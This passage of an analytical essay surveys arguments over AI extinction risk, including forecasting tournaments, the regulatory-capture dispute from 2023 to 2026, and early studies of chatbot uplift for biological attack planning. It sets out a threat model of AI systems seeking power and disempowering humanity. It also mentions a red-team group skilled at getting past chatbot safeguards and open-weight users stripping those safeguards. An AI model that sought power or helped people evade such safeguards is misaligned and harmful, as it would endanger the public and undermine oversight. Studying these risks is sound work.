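### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Richards and colleagues also argued that governments have limited attention and pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a priority must take effort away from dealing with surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. The journal *Nature* made the same argument in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that editorial.

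Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was, and how much it would matter.

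Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in February, 0.25 in June). It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than existential ones throughout. One result, in May, suggested that the extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms. Those who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In June there was a small, insignificant change in the other direction.

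This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the experiments measured opinions just after a single exposure and the critics were mainly worried about funding, expertise and legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same distinction between individual attention and institutional agendas. Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence about institutions from California, where in 2024 the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that doomsday warnings distracted the legislature or governor, although one state in one year can't settle the matter.

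### LeCun's doubts about current designs

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the statements came out, disputed the technology itself. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In talks in 2023 he argued that errors must therefore accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

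(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of error, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never does. LeCun thought human-level AI would need a different design that learns how the physical world behaves and plans within it, and he described one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Since nobody had built such a system, he thought it was too early to worry about controlling one, and compared the worry to demanding safety rules for jet airliners in 1925.

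The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. By the formula, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be impossible at any plausible error rate, but Lean rejects each false step and the model can try again. So the claim that current designs cannot sustain long reasoning has failed, at least where a machine can check the work. LeCun's doubts hold up better where no such checker exists. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Even if he is right that language models will stall, someone may build the better design he is looking for, in which case the danger would only come later.

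### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters often build an estimate of AI risk by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known example, covering the period to 2070. Hadshar, in an account of forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four steps:

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
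| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do very large damage, perhaps over $1 trillion | 65% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Including the further steps from great damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity lowers it to roughly 5%. Small changes in judgement have a large effect on the result. For example, reducing each of the four numbers by a fifth gives 5.5% instead of 14%, before the later steps.

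David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, objected that some of these steps have too little argument behind them. Power would be useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an AI system would seek it to the point of disempowering humanity. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he also questioned whether AI self-improvement would accelerate, because ideas get harder to find and the slowest part of the research process holds back the rest.

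In Carlsmith's defence, he published his steps so that others could replace his numbers, and halving one of them still leaves half the risk. AI progress has made the first two steps look more probable, since companies now build and sell agents that plan. It has done much less to make the third step, the one Thorstad attacks, look probable.

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates of the chance of AI extinction. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts and the physics of orbits. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases or comparable theory to work from, so their estimates rest on personal judgement that nobody can check.

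Their criticism of the numbers is sound, and it applies to reassuring estimates as much as to alarming ones. But a government still has to judge the risk, since a decision to do nothing also assumes that *p* is low. The criticism does support preferring measures with a small *C*, which are worth having across a wide range of values for *p*.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to produce better numbers in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who wrote out their reasons, worked in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Nobody can pay out on a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than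 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's view over four months of paid argument. In a later exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and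 the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of this gap. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question defined extinction more loosely, so the comparison is rough, but the specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters' under this assumption.

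Both sets of figures are open to doubt. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup (a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk very seriously), compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who are more used to such questions, but had no measurement of it.

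The dates for some of the short-range forecasts have now passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The percentages below are the chances they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
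|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists were more accurate than the other group on AI, but not on every subject. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, the specialists more so, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with a person's view of long-term risk.

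The wrong forecasts about AI weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low estimates, their expectation that progress would be slow. But based on their own conditional answers, accepting fast progress should raise their estimates to around 1%, still well below the specialists'.

Even the superforecasters' low estimate of 0.38% implies an expected loss of some 30 million lives in a world of eight billion people. This weakens a popular reply to the warnings. Richards and colleagues compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes any probability, however tiny, seem decisive, but the estimate of 30 million deaths doesn't rely on an infinite penalty. They also compared the risk to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which society sensibly spends little. The superforecasters, however, rated extinction from AI almost ninety times as likely as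 extinction from all natural causes together. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a capability is invented, firms have to build products on it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further, so an AI with a dangerous capability would not quickly gain control of much.

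They argue that the best protection is resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb failures and recover from them. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the recipient's email filter is a better defence. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands because these concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few organisations never making a mistake.

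Since 2025, capability has advanced faster than the word "normal" suggests, but the distinction between capability and use has held up. In Naam's comparison, benchmark extrapolations ran far ahead of the work AI actually did inside OpenAI and Google, which is what slow diffusion would look like. Andreessen has moved towards the same view, arguing in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly in a messy world of eight billion people. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position, with Rishi Bommasani, in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026).

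The argument is weakest where harm doesn't depend on wide adoption. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures, but a criminal doesn't have to go through procurement, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. Resilience, like Thierer's trial and error, also depends on surviving the first failure, which is a safe assumption for fraud and most cyberattacks but much less certain for an engineered pandemic.

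## AI rules and the charge of regulatory capture, 2023 to 2026

Several of the people who asked governments for AI rules in 2023 ran the companies those rules would cover. Critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors and saw the warnings of catastrophe as a way to win support for the rules.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why a company might welcome regulation. From 1976 he reviewed proposed federal rules for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of those rules.

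Yandle named his theory after the two groups who support Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Without ever having to meet, Baptists support the laws on moral grounds and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, the bootleggers get the customers, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle's oldest example of protection through regulation is from the thirteenth century, when London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth woven in the realm had to match the London standard.

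Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The theory explains why a rule attracts support, but not whether alcohol does harm.

### Altman's licences and Andreessen's cartel

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records that a senator asked each witness which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release. He had much more powerful future systems in mind, and said a new law should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models.

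Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the one for new medicines. A campaigner and a company head therefore wanted much the same thing, as Yandle's theory would predict. But Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older and larger company than OpenAI, argued against a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI three weeks later, in the essay that his venture capital firm a16z published. He argued that the bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with "too big to fail" banks and which left those banks larger. But several of them had grown by absorbing failing rivals during the crisis, before the law existed, which weakens the example.

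In July, Marc Andreessen went further, saying on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). He thought they also wanted to stop open-source developers from competing. His firm declined to say which companies he meant. Andreessen had interests of his own, as an investor in technology start-ups and a board member of Meta, which was releasing open-weight models.

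The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted that many safety advocates are sincere but warned that industry could still steer the resulting rules to its own advantage. By November 2023 the technology industry had split roughly as Andreessen described. Slashdot's *Big Tech Wants AI Regulation. The Rest of Silicon Valley is Skeptical*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, says that the largest companies agreed with officials that ground rules were needed, while venture capitalists, the heads of midsize software firms and open-source advocates feared that such laws would eliminate competition.

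### Three rules and their supporters

Three American measures gave critics specific targets for the charge. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025.

| Rule | Who it covered | Main duties | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
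| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs, security and the results of safety tests | The largest developers accepted ground rules; a16z and open-source advocates objected |
| SB 1047 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic gave qualified support after winning changes |
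| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish safety plans and test results, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic for; no other major developer backed it |

The order's compute threshold was several times the usual estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, so at first it covered few models, if any. The order did not require a licence. It listed "substantial benefits to innovation" from open-weight models as well as security risks, such as users removing a model's safeguards, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back (Federal Register, 2023). In its July 2024 report, the department recommended watching for dangers and not restricting open weights for the time being, whereas Andreessen had said policymakers were trying to do the opposite.

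SB 1047 went further, because the state could have sued a developer whose model contributed to mass deaths or enormous damage. The Signal (2024) reported that no existing system had cost as much as the bill's $100 million threshold, and that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against it. Newsom said the bill would stifle innovation, and objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. Supporters of such rules therefore face a dilemma, because a high threshold protects start-ups from the cost of compliance but leaves out some models that might do harm.

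Open-weight developers also objected that SB 1047 could hurt start-ups that fell below its threshold and so owed nothing under it. Such a start-up might build its product on a large model that Meta gave away, and it would suffer if fear of lawsuits led Meta to stop releasing its models. Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control, which solved part of the problem, but developers still feared liability.

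SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty and the compulsory audits, and relied mainly on disclosure. Between Altman's testimony and SB 53, the leading proposals had narrowed from requiring developers to hold a licence to requiring them to publish information.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also raised the concern about regulatory capture, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

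Altman's requests changed too. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that America should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", which Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his testimony two years earlier. The change doesn't settle what he wanted in 2023. If OpenAI had wanted licences to keep out competitors, it had at least as much reason to want them in 2025, when it had more competitors. But the federal government was no longer offering licences, and a company pursuing its own interests would ask for something it could get.

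With no federal law in place, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from acting. A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei called it "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

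The federal government later took back a small part of the role it had given up. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, asks developers of the most advanced models to cooperate with national security reviews. The Congressional Research Service describes this oversight as voluntary and short of licensing, though some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

### Sacks against Anthropic

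The most prominent accusation of regulatory capture came from the White House. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark was an unlikely target, because he had warned a year earlier that regulators seldom give power back.

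*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, then accused safety groups of trying to impose AI laws on the whole country through California. It also reports that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owned a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", and that Amodei published a statement rejecting "inaccurate claims" about it. Amodei said he agreed with Vance on the need to maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones.

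The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker spoke on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange in detail. Amodei said Anthropic tried to design rules that would slow the leading developers and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and said the rules should leave room for open-weight models.

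Sacks answered that any agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that American companies would have to wait for approval of their models, while China would not impose the same delay on its own companies. He added that frontier AI was too powerful to centralise. The newsletter *taxi driver* pointed out that a technology can be too dangerous both to centralise and to distribute, and that the United States already treats guns this way.

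Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI content. The restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they are a poor comparison for the AI industry. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so a long approval process could matter far more to a new AI developer. The delay is a fair objection to the licences Altman proposed in 2023, and perhaps to the federal powers Amodei would ask for in November 2026. It doesn't apply to SB 53, under which a developer publishes its safety plan and can release its model without approval.

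### What capture would predict

If large AI companies were using safety rules to shut out competitors, one would expect the leading companies to lobby for the rules. One would also expect the rules to burden small companies at least as much as large ones, and compliance to cost newcomers more relative to their size.

All three American measures had thresholds that exempted ordinary start-ups, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture. But exemptions can also result from lobbying. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, recounts how the French start-up Mistral sought an exemption from the European Union's AI Act with the help of a co-founder who had been a senior French official. A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, unless somebody updates it.

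Compliance costs usually favour large companies, because much of the expense is the same whatever the company's size. Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year to follow. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. If companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, as they are from SB 53's heaviest duties, the smaller company pays nothing and no covered company pays more than 1% of its revenue.

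Large AI companies could still use regulatory capture to gain an advantage over one another. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. This fits SB 53 fairly well, because Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023 and the law made its largest competitors publish one too. Those competitors were OpenAI, Google and Meta, not the start-ups Sacks said he was defending.

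The charge is hardest to reconcile with the companies' lobbying record. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of experts from government, universities and think tanks, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so the term covers lobbying for weak rules as well as strict ones. Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those experts said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

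Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but they did see a great deal of influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, such as the argument that regulation would make the US lose a race with China, which Sacks would later use. According to the study, trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and many companies were less supportive of regulation in private than in public. A 2026 study described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can show which methods companies used, but not how much those methods changed the law.

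The interviews are nearly three years old, and one of the experts' reasons no longer applies. An expert told Wei and colleagues that developers were not yet using regulation to keep out competitors because they had not managed to commercialise their products. By August 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so it now has a valuable position to protect.

A future licensing agency would be easier to capture than a disclosure law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, says the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and frontier AI meets all three conditions. An agency that approves models would have to hire from the industry or learn from it, and one of the experts in the 2024 interviews expected officials to move between the regulator and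 the industry on a scale similar to that in the defence sector. The libertarian magazine Reason describes a similar problem in regulatory "sandboxes", where companies test products together under official supervision and can learn what their competitors are building.

The charge is therefore a reasonable warning about licences, but it is poorly supported as a description of the rules California considered. Under the broader definition, if investors and AI companies persuaded the government to drop rules that would have protected the public, that was also capture.

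### Money on both sides

Sacks also claimed that donors' money was used to manufacture the public's fear of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that his evidence for this "Doomer Industrial Complex" came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on AI technopanic. She had mapped hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, including Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor. It replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and wants the benefits too.

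The donors' investments support Sacks's case more than the total they donated does. Moskovitz, Tallinn and FTX all invested in Anthropic in its early years, so some of those who funded the warnings also owned part of a company that might gain from the rules.

It is much harder to show that the money changed public opinion. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to be evidence of the donations' effect. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. If the donors meant to make the public fear extinction, this suggests they mostly failed.

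The industry has put money into elections. In 2023 a16z said it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 to elect supporters of light regulation in the 2026 midterms. It had more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Meta set up its own committees for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

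These sums are not directly comparable. The $1 billion covers many years and includes research, some of it technical work at OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the committees raised their money to win elections in a single cycle. So the larger sum doesn't show that safety advocates have more political power. Lobbying is a better comparison, and industry had far more lobbyists. Of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, 85% worked for industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

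### Why a motive does not refute a warning

If Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, the company's warnings are weaker evidence, but the danger is no less likely.

By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a warning should multiply the odds that the danger is real by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, and *b* is the chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were not. Suppose a listener starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning from an honest expert who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real, and 20% of the time if it were not, multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 19, or about 17%. A warning from a company that would give it 80% of the time in either case multiplies the odds by one, so the listener should stay at 5%.

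A company's warning would count against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when their products were safe than when they were dangerous. That could be true, since a company with a dangerous product might prefer to keep quiet about it, but it is a different argument from the charge of regulatory capture.

Likewise, an investor who would call AI safe whether or not it was gives the listener no reason to lower the 5%. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture serve their own interests. Their examples include a16z and LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time.

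Andreessen agreed in his a16z essay that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that the arguments deserved an answer on their merits. He then questioned motives himself, describing paid AI safety researchers as bootleggers. A critic who wants to lower the 5% figure needs evidence about the danger itself, such as a trial in which people using an AI model do no better at a dangerous task than people without one.

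## First tests of the bioweapons warning, 2023 to 2024

In January 2024, researchers published the first controlled trials of that kind, which used planning a biological attack as the dangerous task. Biology had become the main concrete example of an AI catastrophe, partly because a pandemic is one of the few ways a small group might kill millions of people. Attack is also much cheaper than defence. A university laboratory might revive a dangerous virus for $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion, according to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

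*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), given to a Senate subcommittee in July, argued that the risk of losing control of AI was too abstract and distant to make good policy about directly. Amodei instead drew senators' attention to dangers two or three years away, above all in biology. His company, Anthropic, had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether chatbots could supply specialist knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. He said they could do so only "incompletely and unreliably", but saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years they would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. He offered the details only in private briefings, so outsiders could not check the study, but they would be able to check his forecast when it came due between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

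The theory behind the warning is that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, adapt the explanation to a beginner, and mention problems the user didn't know to ask about. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a tutor might have pointed out. The paper calls it an open question whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such things any better than a search engine.

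The biology warning also suited the critics, because a claim about what a chatbot can teach a beginner is narrow enough to test. They also thought that information was the easy part of a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues credit Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who considers fears of catastrophe vastly overhyped, with pointing out that an attack requires planning but that planning alone is not enough.

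### The MIT classroom exercise

The most widely reported early evidence came from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four students with no scientific training spent an hour trying to get GPT-4 and three other chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them, and offered ways to make up for a lack of laboratory skill.

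Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". This prediction rests on an important condition, that scientists first establish which viruses could cause a pandemic. News coverage was less careful. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, describes how a report in *Science* led to others, which helped bring the subject to senior policymakers' attention. Before an international summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

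The main objection was that no comparison group of students had tried the same task with only the internet. If students could have found the same material with a search engine, the chatbots had added little except speed. The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject, but not that they made anyone more dangerous.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this objection into a general method. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it works for any chatbot. An analyst first describes the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and then estimates what the model adds. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers could complete a step using the internet, and 3% could if they also had a chatbot. The marginal risk at that step is one percentage point, however alarming the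 chatbot's answers look.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | What the MIT exercise established |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | Clear: untrained people trying to start a pandemic |
| 2. Existing risk | How great the danger is without the model | No estimate |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents the harm, and how well | Touched on the checks DNA suppliers make on orders, without measuring how well defences work |
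| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | How much the model adds to existing tools | None, because nobody worked with the internet alone |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences could cope | Not tested |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to be true for the conclusion to hold | One condition stated, but written advice would also have to lead to success in a laboratory |

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, but did not score the MIT exercise themselves. They found six of the seven incomplete. The biological weapons study fully met only the first step. They stressed that a study with a low score is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient evidence that a model has added to the danger.

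The method puts the burden of proof on whoever gives the warning. The fourth row doesn't distinguish a danger nobody has measured from one that researchers have measured and found to be small, which matters far more for a pandemic than for a phishing email.

### RAND's planning exercise

RAND published its study on 25 January 2024. Mouton and colleagues recruited 12 teams of three to play attackers in four fictional scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

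A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological score *B* and its operational score *O*:

viability = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.0.

| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
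| Internet and chatbot A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and chatbot B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A *p*-value of 0.64 means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to carry out, and the experts rated all of them between untenable and problematic.

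Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. If chatbots improved plans by half a point, a study of this size would miss the effect more than 80% of the time.

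The result is also harder to interpret because Chatbot A declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. One team said it was "hard to even use as a research assistant". Because RAND tested the chatbots with their safeguards on, the result is weaker evidence about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. RAND did add a team experienced in getting past safeguards, and it earned the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the team's success in biology to careful reading of published research, not to the chatbot.

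The exercise also ended with a document, and nobody attempted the laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder than the planning. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024) describes RAND's publicity as less cautious, quoting a statement that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state actor. Anyone who calls it an exaggeration to infer a pandemic threat from one hour in a classroom should say the same about inferring safety from 12 teams.

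### OpenAI's larger study

Six days after RAND, OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them, which they used under supervision at a secure site. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

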